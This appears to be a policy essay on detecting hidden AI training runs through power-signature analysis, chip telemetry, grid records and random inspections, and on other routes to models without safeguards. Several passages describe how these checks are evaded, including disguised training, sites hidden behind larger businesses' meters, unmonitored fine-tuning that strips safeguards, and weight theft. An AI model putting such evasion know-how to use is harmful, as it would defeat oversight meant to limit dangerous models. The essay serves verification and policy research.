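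In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite pictures recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less. Four is a small number, but the misses are easy to explain, because a data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container.

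Electricity records are also most useful for finding large sites. A utility would notice a customer who used 10 megawatts day and night, although some smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also do. Koopmanschap and Barten report an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for an authority to check one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

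These methods should catch someone who rebuilds a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B on 10,000 H100s in one place. But 1,000 H100s are enough to train the 8-billion-parameter example, or a model like gpt-oss-120b in about five months. A building with 1,000 H100s looks ordinary from above. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if owners deliberately conceal their sites, outsiders can't rule out hidden clusters of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

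### Training inside a declared data centre

An attacker might instead use a data centre that the authority already knows about. The owner could declare that the chips only run finished models, which is called inference, while using some of the chips to train a new one. Inspectors would then need a way to tell training from inference without trusting the owner.

One way to find an undeclared training run is to measure a data centre's power use several times a second. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. This cycle repeats about once a second. During inference, requests arrive and finish at irregular times, so power use usually has no steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that looks for the rhythm of training.

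The rhythm drifts because each training step has to wait for the slowest chip. A test that looked for one fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% once the rhythm drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes. Their program divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping stretches of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies. It then picks one frequency in each stretch to get the highest possible score

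V = (1/36) × (Σ L − Σ J)

L measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much stronger the chosen frequency is than the typical one in the same stretch. J is the number of steps the choice moves up or down the list of frequencies from one stretch to the next. A slowly drifting rhythm scores high because the program can follow it in small steps. When power use is irregular, the strongest frequency keeps jumping, so the score is low.

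Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute recordings without a large training run would cause a false alarm. At that threshold, the program detected at least 96% of simulated runs that nobody had tried to hide. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so at a rate of 1%, an innocent data centre would set off about three false alarms a day. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from many periods. They compare each period's score with 5,000 scores from recordings without a large training run. If a share p of those scores are at least as high, the period gets the value

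e = 1/(2√p)

and the program multiplies these values together as the day goes on. A typical period, with p at 0.5, multiplies the total by 0.71, while one with p at 0.01 multiplies it by 5. The program raises an alarm only when the total passes 1,000. This happened on 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

The most effective disguise tested hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the detection program still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. With the disguise, a small test model also needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality.

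All these recordings came from a computer model of a data centre. Published measurements support its simulation of training, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the simulation of inference themselves and have not checked it against real readings. The program also responds to anything with a rhythm similar to training's, which may include some large batches of inference. The smallest training runs they tested made up a fifth of the data centre's AI load, while a rebuild on 1,000 chips in a data centre with 10,000 would make up only about a tenth.

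Monitoring each chip separately avoids that last problem. NVIDIA's chips already provide nine readings that a program can collect every second, including temperature, power, memory use and how busy the chip is. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected these readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, and about half of those were disguised. The others were inference or unrelated work, such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, which labels each 30-second stretch as training or not, was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else.

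Training is hard to disguise partly because adjusting the weights takes a lot of extra computation. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, Rahman and Tajdari left out one kind at a time when building it, then tested it on the missing kind. It recognised 92.2% of the disguised training on average, and at least 99.6% when the training used several chips. Its worst results, from 43% to 87%, were for disguises they had designed with full knowledge of an earlier version.

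A company that rents out chips could already use a classifier like this, because it controls the machines that collect the readings. But the company would learn only that a customer was training something, as many customers do, so it would still have to ask what. If the suspect owns the chips, an authority can't trust the readings until manufacturers build chips that protect the readings from tampering.

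False alarms would also be common. Among 10,000 chips doing inference, the classifier would wrongly flag about 300 at any moment, so an authority would have to look for chips that were flagged repeatedly. In principle, the classifier could also detect the two-minute fine-tuning job that removes a safeguard, since the job fills four 30-second stretches. But that job looks like any other fine-tuning, and an attacker can run it on an unmonitored chip.

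An authority could also limit the network speed between machines, which would make large training runs impractical rather than detect them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this on two machines with two chips each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the machines, and inference about 10 kilobytes. They conclude that a limit of 1 megabyte a second would prevent ordinary training from finishing in a reasonable time, and that such limits can also work against DiLoCo, a training method that needs much less communication. But these limits would not stop a model from being rebuilt on one machine, as the 6.9-billion-parameter model was in 12 weeks.

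### Small sites on the power grid

A site with 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered, is too small for satellites to find. Parshall examined whether electricity records could reveal one. An H100 server uses about 1 kilowatt per chip during training, and Parshall adds 60% for cooling, so the site would use about 26 kilowatts, compared with 1.2 for an average American home. Parshall therefore thinks a home is a very unlikely place for such a site, especially as the home would need extra air conditioning all year.

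Business premises are more plausible sites. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. But most businesses close at night, so their average use is about half of their peak. A training site runs at nearly full power constantly. In a sample of 796 buildings that used at least 50 kilowatts, only six had an average above 90% of their peak in a typical month. A training site with its own meter would stand out, and inspectors could visit the few ordinary buildings with similar power use.

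Utilities have found hidden sites of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that they did so at some 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and compared the electricity it sent down each line with the amount its customers paid for. It cut the theft by more than 80%, mostly before this comparison was fully working. This is good evidence that a utility can find thousands of small sites, but the comparison detects only electricity that nobody pays for, so it would miss a secret training run whose operator paid the bill.

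A site that shares a meter with a larger business is the hardest to find. Parshall assumes that the site would go unnoticed if the business used at least 128 kilowatts or so, five times as much as the site. Parshall uses this threshold to estimate that about 235,000 premises in the United States could hide such a site.

Instruments on power lines might detect the rhythm of a training run's power use from outside the building. Parshall tested this by adding the power use of real training jobs to recordings from two campuses. A detector found some jobs in every hour at some meters but could not distinguish them from background power use at others. It also produced about one false alarm per line per day. At that rate, the country's 200,000 local lines would produce about six million false alarms a month.

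### How many inspections would it take?

Since electricity records can't pick out a site behind a larger business's meter, inspectors would have to visit premises at random. Suppose a run uses m hidden sites among N possible premises, and inspectors visit k of the premises. The chance that they miss one particular site is 1 − k/N, so the chance that they miss every site is about

(1 − k/N)^m

For a 95% chance of finding at least one site, this has to equal 0.05, which gives

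k = N(1 − 0.05^(1/m))

Parshall's results correspond to an N of about 234,300. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over two years would need 131 sites with 16 chips each, so the formula gives 234,300 × (1 − 0.9774), or about 5,300 visits (2,650 a year). A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 sites, and finding one of them would take about 48,200 visits (24,100 a year). When m is large, the formula is close to 3N/m, so a tenth as many sites means roughly ten times as many visits.

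The table also gives Parshall's worst case, in which inspectors don't know how large the hidden sites are and small sites may be inside much larger businesses.

| Hidden run (FLOP) | Sites with 16 chips | Visits a year | Visits a year, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,650 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. A new agency of similar size could cover all of these runs, or all but the smallest in the worst case.

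The main figures are optimistic in other ways. They depend on inspectors always finding the chips when they visit the right premises. If half of those visits failed, inspectors would need twice as many. The figures also depend on electricity records revealing every site in a business too small to hide it. Parshall tested a simple rule on records from 804 real meters, flagging any customer whose monthly use rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. Parshall estimates that this rule would miss 17% to 26% of sites in such businesses, which raises the number of visits for 16-chip sites by a factor of 1.9. With both corrections, finding a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 92,000 visits a year, and a run of 10²⁶ would take about 10,000.

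An authority can make runs easier to find by forcing them onto more sites. MIRI's draft treaty originally limited unregistered clusters only by their speed. But some older chips have over three times as much memory as H100s for the same speed, which lets a small site train a larger model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory per cluster, the amount in 16 H100s.

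Rahman estimates that this limit would reduce the largest model that fits on one unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An attacker would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50% more. MIRI's earlier announcement put the extra cost higher, at nearly double. The effect seems to depend on internet speed. With the faster connections Parshall assumes, the limit adds only 2 sites to the 13 needed for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it raises the number for 10²⁶ FLOP from 131 to 298.

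The limit doesn't affect small models. The 8-billion-parameter example and Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter DNA model, would both fit on one site. A copy of gpt-oss-120b would not, so the limit would make that model harder to rebuild.

### A rebuild on one site

With only one site, m is 1 and the formula becomes 0.95N, so inspectors would have to visit 95% of the premises, or about 223,000. At 30,000 visits a year, this would take more than seven years.

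The next table applies the formula to four rebuilds. Under Parshall's assumptions, 16 H100s could perform about 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP in two years, so dividing the size of each rebuild by that figure gives the minimum number of sites. An attacker would need a few more, because spreading a run over several sites wastes some computation.

| Model to rebuild | FLOP | Sites | Visits a year for a 95% chance |
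|---|---|---|---|
| Text model, 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1 | 111,000 |
| Evo 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 74,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 41,000 |
| Size of Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 47 | 7,200 |

An agency the size of OSHA could find only the largest of these rebuilds. Random inspections are much better suited to Parshall's purpose of catching people who train the most advanced models than to closing the from-scratch loophole.

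The smallest models are even harder to protect because inspectors have less time. They would have to visit about 5,300 premises a day for a 95% chance of finding the six-week rebuild of the 6.9-billion-parameter model before it ended. The simple rule for electricity records wouldn't help, because it flags a customer only after six months of higher use.

As training methods improve, an attacker will need fewer sites to rebuild a large model. If methods improve threefold each year, in three years an attacker will need only two sites to rebuild a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B. Inspectors would then have to make about 91,000 visits a year instead of 7,200.

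### Narrowing the search

An authority can't make a small rebuild use more than one site, but it can reduce N, the number of premises worth visiting. If a sales record or a tip narrowed the search to 1,000 premises, visiting 950 of them would give a 95% chance of finding a single site.

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and every sale or disposal. This should work well for new chips because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of them. Existing chips are harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16 chips.

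The registry would be more useful if inspectors could verify where chips were. In one proposal, a server at a known location sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This could show that a chip had left the country, but not which building it was in. Another proposal is for chips to stop working unless the owner regularly renews a licence. Rahman wrote in May 2026 that existing chips had neither feature and that manufacturers couldn't add either to chips that lacked suitable built-in software.

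Informants can tell inspectors which building to search. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes whistleblower programmes alongside technical checks on chips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. According to Rahman, the Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of AI chip export rules. Nobody yet offers rewards for reporting an unauthorised training run.

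MIRI expects informants to expose any large network because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, but rebuilds involve far fewer people. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip site needs about one repair a year, so one or two technicians could look after 130 sites. Electricians, internet providers and the staff of the host business might also notice something unusual. But a six-week run at one site might need no repairs, and perhaps only the attacker and the host would know about it.

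Financial records are also most useful for large runs. A private company would struggle to hide the $441 million of hardware needed to secretly rebuild Llama 3.1-405B, but many businesses could spend half a million dollars on 16 H100s without attracting attention. Rahman suggests that an authority could audit suspicious chip purchases, much as banks already look for customers who split a large payment into small ones to avoid reporting rules.

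The table shows how far each measure has got and how effective Rahman expects it to be if governments adopt it.

| Measure | Status in 2026 | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | Proposed | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower rewards | In use for financial fraud; proposed for training runs | High | Low |
| Memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes | In MIRI's draft treaty | Medium | Medium |
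| Inspections at short notice | Used for nuclear weapons until 2022; proposed for AI | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are Rahman's judgments about large runs spread over many sites. Whistleblower rewards would probably be less effective against a rebuild on one site, and the memory limit would have no effect there unless the model was too big to fit within it.

### Privacy, private power and other countries

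A company could let its chips be monitored without showing anyone its data or model, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses only physical readings. Electricity records are more sensitive. Sacramento's utility sent police lists of customers who used a lot of power, as possible cannabis growers, and campaigners sued. According to court filings that Parshall cites, the utility lowered its threshold for high use from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month to 2,800 between 2014 and 2023. A search for training sites could expand in the same way, because smaller and smaller runs can be dangerous.

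Parshall leaves privacy out of the study but notes that American law protects businesses from searches less strongly than it protects homes. Random inspections would still be a heavy burden, and nearly all of them would be of innocent businesses. To find a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would visit about 48,200 premises over two years and could expect to find fewer than three of the 13 hidden sites.

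Parshall also leaves out electricity that doesn't come from the grid. A large factory with its own power station still leaves records, since it has to report how much it generates and a meter measures any electricity it sells. No similar estimate exists for small sites with a private supply, so the number of possible hiding places is higher than 235,000. Chip registries and informants could still help, since they don't depend on electricity records.

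Undeclared runs in other countries are harder to find. Satellites can photograph a data centre without the host government's permission, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a model. Finding that out takes meters or inspectors on site. Parshall's method depends on trustworthy records from domestic utilities, which a government could withhold or falsify to hide its own run. An American reward scheme would also have trouble reaching people who work on a secret project for a foreign state.

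Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. According to Rahman, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities at short notice 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. But those inspectors had a limited number of known facilities to visit. Under a treaty that covered 16-chip clusters, governments would have to let foreign inspectors into ordinary businesses or trust each other to inspect their own.

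Much of the evidence about detecting small sites still comes from calculation. Parshall took the number of sites from Rahman's simulation. Nobody has measured how often an inspector would recognise hidden chips, or what a run spread over many sites looks like on the power grid. A government could find out by secretly setting up a few 16-chip sites and asking its own inspectors to look for them.

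## What other routes to an unprotected model would remain?

Finding hidden chips stops only attackers who need a large training run, and many don't. They can download a model that never had tamper-resistant safeguards, train their own model on a protected model's answers, or steal a company's weights. They can also wait for a developer to publish a better model without safeguards.

The decision rule from earlier can cover these routes with one more quantity, Q, which is the training compute that the cheapest of them takes. The attacker then gives up only if

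min(R, Q) > min(B, D)

As before, R is the compute needed to remove a safeguard, B is the attacker's budget, and D is the detection limit. If an equally capable model without safeguards is already online, Q is zero and the condition fails, no matter how good the safeguard and the inspectors are.

### Models that are already online

Nobody can take back a published model, so the about 7,000 models without safeguards that Casper counted on Hugging Face in November 2025 will stay in circulation. Casper also cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse. It found that offenders prefer open models for making such images because the models run offline, where no company can check what they produce.

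The risk from weapons depends less on the number of unprotected models than on the ability of the best one, and open-weight models have been catching up with the best closed models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Most of the capable open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, now come from China.

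This lag limits what a safeguard can achieve. Suppose a company published its best closed model today with perfect safeguards, while other developers went on publishing without them. If the lag for hacking held in other subjects too, an equally capable unprotected model would appear in four to seven months. The three years of protection in the earlier calculations would shrink to months, although specialised models such as Evo 2 might stay ahead for longer because fewer developers make them. A safeguard would achieve nothing on a model that was only as good as existing unprotected ones. Older models can also become more dangerous after release, as people find better ways to fine-tune and run them.

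### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. This doesn't require the other model's weights, so it works on closed models too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 statement for the company that distillation takes much less computation than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese companies to within a few months of the leading American models, though not past them.

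That month, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science office, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of using distillation to copy Anthropic's models when it trained Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Kratsios also said Moonshot used a special platform to try to avoid detection and went through Thailand to use export-controlled NVIDIA servers, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). An open letter from American technology companies defends distillation as a common technique and asks governments to deal with unlawful copying separately. The letter doesn't mention Kimi or Moonshot, although CEPA, a think tank, wrote that the companies had used it to reject the charge.

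How much compute distillation saves depends on whether the attacker already has a suitable base model. Suppose an attacker downloads an unprotected base model with 8 billion parameters and trains it on a billion tokens of a stronger model's answers. By the rule of thumb, the training takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 33 hours and $90 on one H100. That is 1/15,000 of the compute needed to pretrain a model this size in the earlier example. The resulting model would probably remain weaker than a much larger teacher model. An attacker without a suitable base model would still have to pretrain one, so distillation would save much less. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot needed restricted servers abroad despite using distillation.

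Some safeguards survive distillation better than others. If the teacher was trained on filtered data, distillation can't give the student the missing knowledge, so the attacker would still have to find that material elsewhere. SpecDef would fail because it works by rearranging the teacher's layers, and the student has ordinary layers that anyone can fine-tune. A company that runs a closed model can at least look for customers who send suspiciously many queries, but nobody can monitor queries to an open-weight teacher that an attacker runs privately.

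Truth on the Market reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions within hours of the accusation. An article in Lawfare, a law and security publication, argues that such penalties restrict what Chinese developers can obtain without changing their reasons for wanting it. While Washington debated penalties, Chinese cities were competing to subsidise AI companies. The city of Beijing offered vouchers for computing power.

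### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights doesn't need to train anything, so the cost of rebuilding the model is no obstacle. A model the size of Llama 3.1-405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take less than two hours. The thief could then run it on 16 H100s, which together have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone own that many without registering them.

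Closed models are more valuable to steal than open ones because they are more capable, and they may be less protected once stolen. Their developers rely partly on filters and on the power to ban customers, and a thief who has the weights can avoid both. A company could build tamper-resistant safeguards into its closed models in case of theft, but the methods that have resisted tampering best so far also make a model less accurate or harder to adapt.

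Monitoring training runs would not reveal the theft of a model, so the main protection is the company's own security. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, warns that people could use digital theft or intermediaries to get around export controls on open models, as they already do with chips.

### One developer is enough

Nearly all capable developers would have to use tamper-resistant safeguards, and today that is far from the case. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Their example is Meta, which published its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

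If only one developer adopted tamper-resistant safeguards, it would probably lose users to competitors whose models were easier to adapt. Chinese developers would have a further reason to refuse. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, China can't match the United States in hardware, so it releases its models for developers around the world to improve, which partly offsets American controls on chips. A safeguard like SpecDef, which blocks fine-tuning, would defeat that purpose.

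Beijing may restrict its open models anyway. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss curbs on foreign access to their best models, up to a ban on public release. On October 16, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology already in the public domain and offer simpler licences for open-source exports. The draft would also exempt access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so foreigners could still distill models that China had stopped publishing.

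CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published the same month, presents the draft as a sign that China may be moving away from open weights. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, also expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. Catherine Thorbecke is more cautious in her Straits Times column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), and thinks Beijing is only making clear that it could cut off the supply of open models. An August article in Tech Policy Press points out that Chinese officials could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, and infers that they did not consider the risk unacceptable.

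American policy is also lenient towards open weights. In August, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review exempts open-weight models from American companies. The White House had no plans to publish the rules, and in October *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the rules cover as an open question. If Hess is right, the exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer can withdraw a faulty closed model but not an open-weight one.

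In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone until July 1. Developers lose this control once they publish a model's weights, so Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a September article for Lawfare, that export controls can still help with open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For a new model, the last chokepoint is just before release.

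Amodei proposes acting at that point by requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. MacCarthy (2026) makes the same case in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global and include China, and thinks limited cooperation is possible because biological weapons threaten China too. AsiaOne reports that in September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which gives such cooperation a small basis.

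Compute monitoring could help here because the companies that publish the best open-weight models train them openly, in large runs that an authority could easily identify. A government that had to approve such a run could make resistant safeguards a condition of publishing the model. Unlike detecting secret rebuilds, this wouldn't require a search for hidden chips, but the government would have to be willing to impose the condition.

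### The case for open weights

In July 2026, American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other organisations responded with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think openness may be one of the best routes to safety, because it lets many outsiders look for faults, whereas relying on a few closed models would leave a few companies in control of critical technology. Google and OpenAI also backed the letter, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban and that harmless open-weight models are a public good.

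The argument about research is strong. Casper, who spends much of his time on the risks of open weights, says it is hard to overstate how much open weights help safety research. Nearly all the experiments described earlier on resistant safeguards needed models whose weights outsiders could change.

Open weights also matter to countries that can't train their own models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, counts 40 language-model projects that disclosed their approach. Of these, 19 built on an open-weight model, 17 started from scratch and 4 did both. But free weights don't guarantee independence. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China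 gives models away in order to sell the products around them and make other countries dependent on it.

Tamper-resistant weights would address much of this, because developers could keep publishing their models. A government could still adapt a model trained on filtered data to its own language and laws. Monitoring is harder to reconcile with these aims, since it would affect the 21 projects that train at least one model from scratch. Under MIRI's draft agreement, for example, a country that wanted to train a national model with more than 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, so two countries that already lead in AI would decide which others could train such models.

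Restrictions on access can also push people towards suppliers that nobody oversees. *The Open-Weight Paradox* gives the example of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. At about $31,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, enough for more than 300 clusters of 16.

Critics also suspect the motives of companies that sell closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and others think stricter scrutiny of open weights could protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei answers that safety tests would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. His answer works for tests of leading models but not for monitoring meant to catch rebuilds, which has to cover much smaller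 training runs.

In the United States, a rule that forbids publishing weights without safeguards might also face a free-speech challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Rules about chips and training runs are probably less open to this challenge, because they don't restrict what anyone may publish.

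### How much would an unprotected model help an attacker?

This effort makes sense only if an unprotected model makes an attack much more likely to succeed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

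Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. These results are the best evidence that the added danger is small, at least for beginners, because they measure lab work rather than answers to questions.

The trial still can't rule out a moderate benefit. So few people finished that AI could have multiplied the success rate by anything from 0.25 to 2.6. People with AI got further through almost every procedure, and 69% of them learned to grow cells, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at the core tasks about 1.3 times as likely, again with a wide margin of error. That would raise a success rate of 6.6% to 8.7%. By a standard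 calculation, a trial would need about 2,000 people in each group to detect such a difference reliably.

The models also date from mid-2025. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in biology, as they do in hacking, anyone could download a model with similar abilities by early 2026. The best open-weight models have improved since then. The trial doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who can already do the bench work and may need help only with the plan.

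Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result when they tested novices on computer-based tasks. Novices gave accurate answers about four times as often with AI as with the internet alone. On three of the four tests with expert scores available, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The AI models often did even better on their own. The models in both studies dated from mid-2025, so they are unlikely to explain the different results. A more likely reason is that AI helps much more with knowledge and planning than with handling cells and equipment.

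Zhang and colleagues also found that about 90% of participants had little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. Some attackers may therefore not need an unprotected model, because they can already get enough information from a closed one, and neither tamper-resistant weights nor compute monitoring would prevent that.

### Defences outside the model

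Casper describes split deployment, a middle option between publishing a model's weights and keeping them private. The developer publishes most of the layers but runs the rest on its own servers. Users can adapt the public part, and the developer can still refuse service to someone who misuses the model. But researchers have yet to show that this is secure and efficient, and users would depend on the developer's servers, which many of them want to avoid. Özcan and colleagues propose deciding case by case, with wider release only for models that have passed a rigorous risk assessment.

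Another approach is to accept that attackers will get capable models and make attacks harder to carry out. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. In the laboratory trial, participants had to choose DNA fragments for one of the core tasks, and a supplier could stop a real attacker at that step. Screening works equally well whether the attacker's advice came from a stolen model, a distilled one or a textbook, and it doesn't weaken as training gets cheaper.

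Screening also has an adoption problem, because an attacker needs only one DNA company that doesn't check orders. But DNA companies have to find customers, so a government can locate them far more easily than a cluster of 16 chips behind a larger business's electricity meter. A harder problem is that a protein model might design a dangerous sequence unlike anything on the screening list. Screening also doesn't prevent hacking or other attacks that don't need made-to-order DNA.

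If such defences are the real goal, tamper-resistant weights need to hold only until the defences are ready. How long that takes depends on the threat. The signatories of the NVIDIA letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. This is persuasive for software, because a model that finds a flaw can also help fix it, and a lead of four to seven months might be enough to repair many important programs. Amodei doubts that the argument applies to biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

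For biology, resistant weights could provide enough time only if nearly every capable developer used them. By the essay's figures, if removing a safeguard from Evo 2 cost nearly as much as rebuilding the model, the safeguard could keep people with less than $100,000 from getting an unprotected version for about three years, even without any monitoring. But that delay would end as soon as one unprotected model of similar ability appeared.
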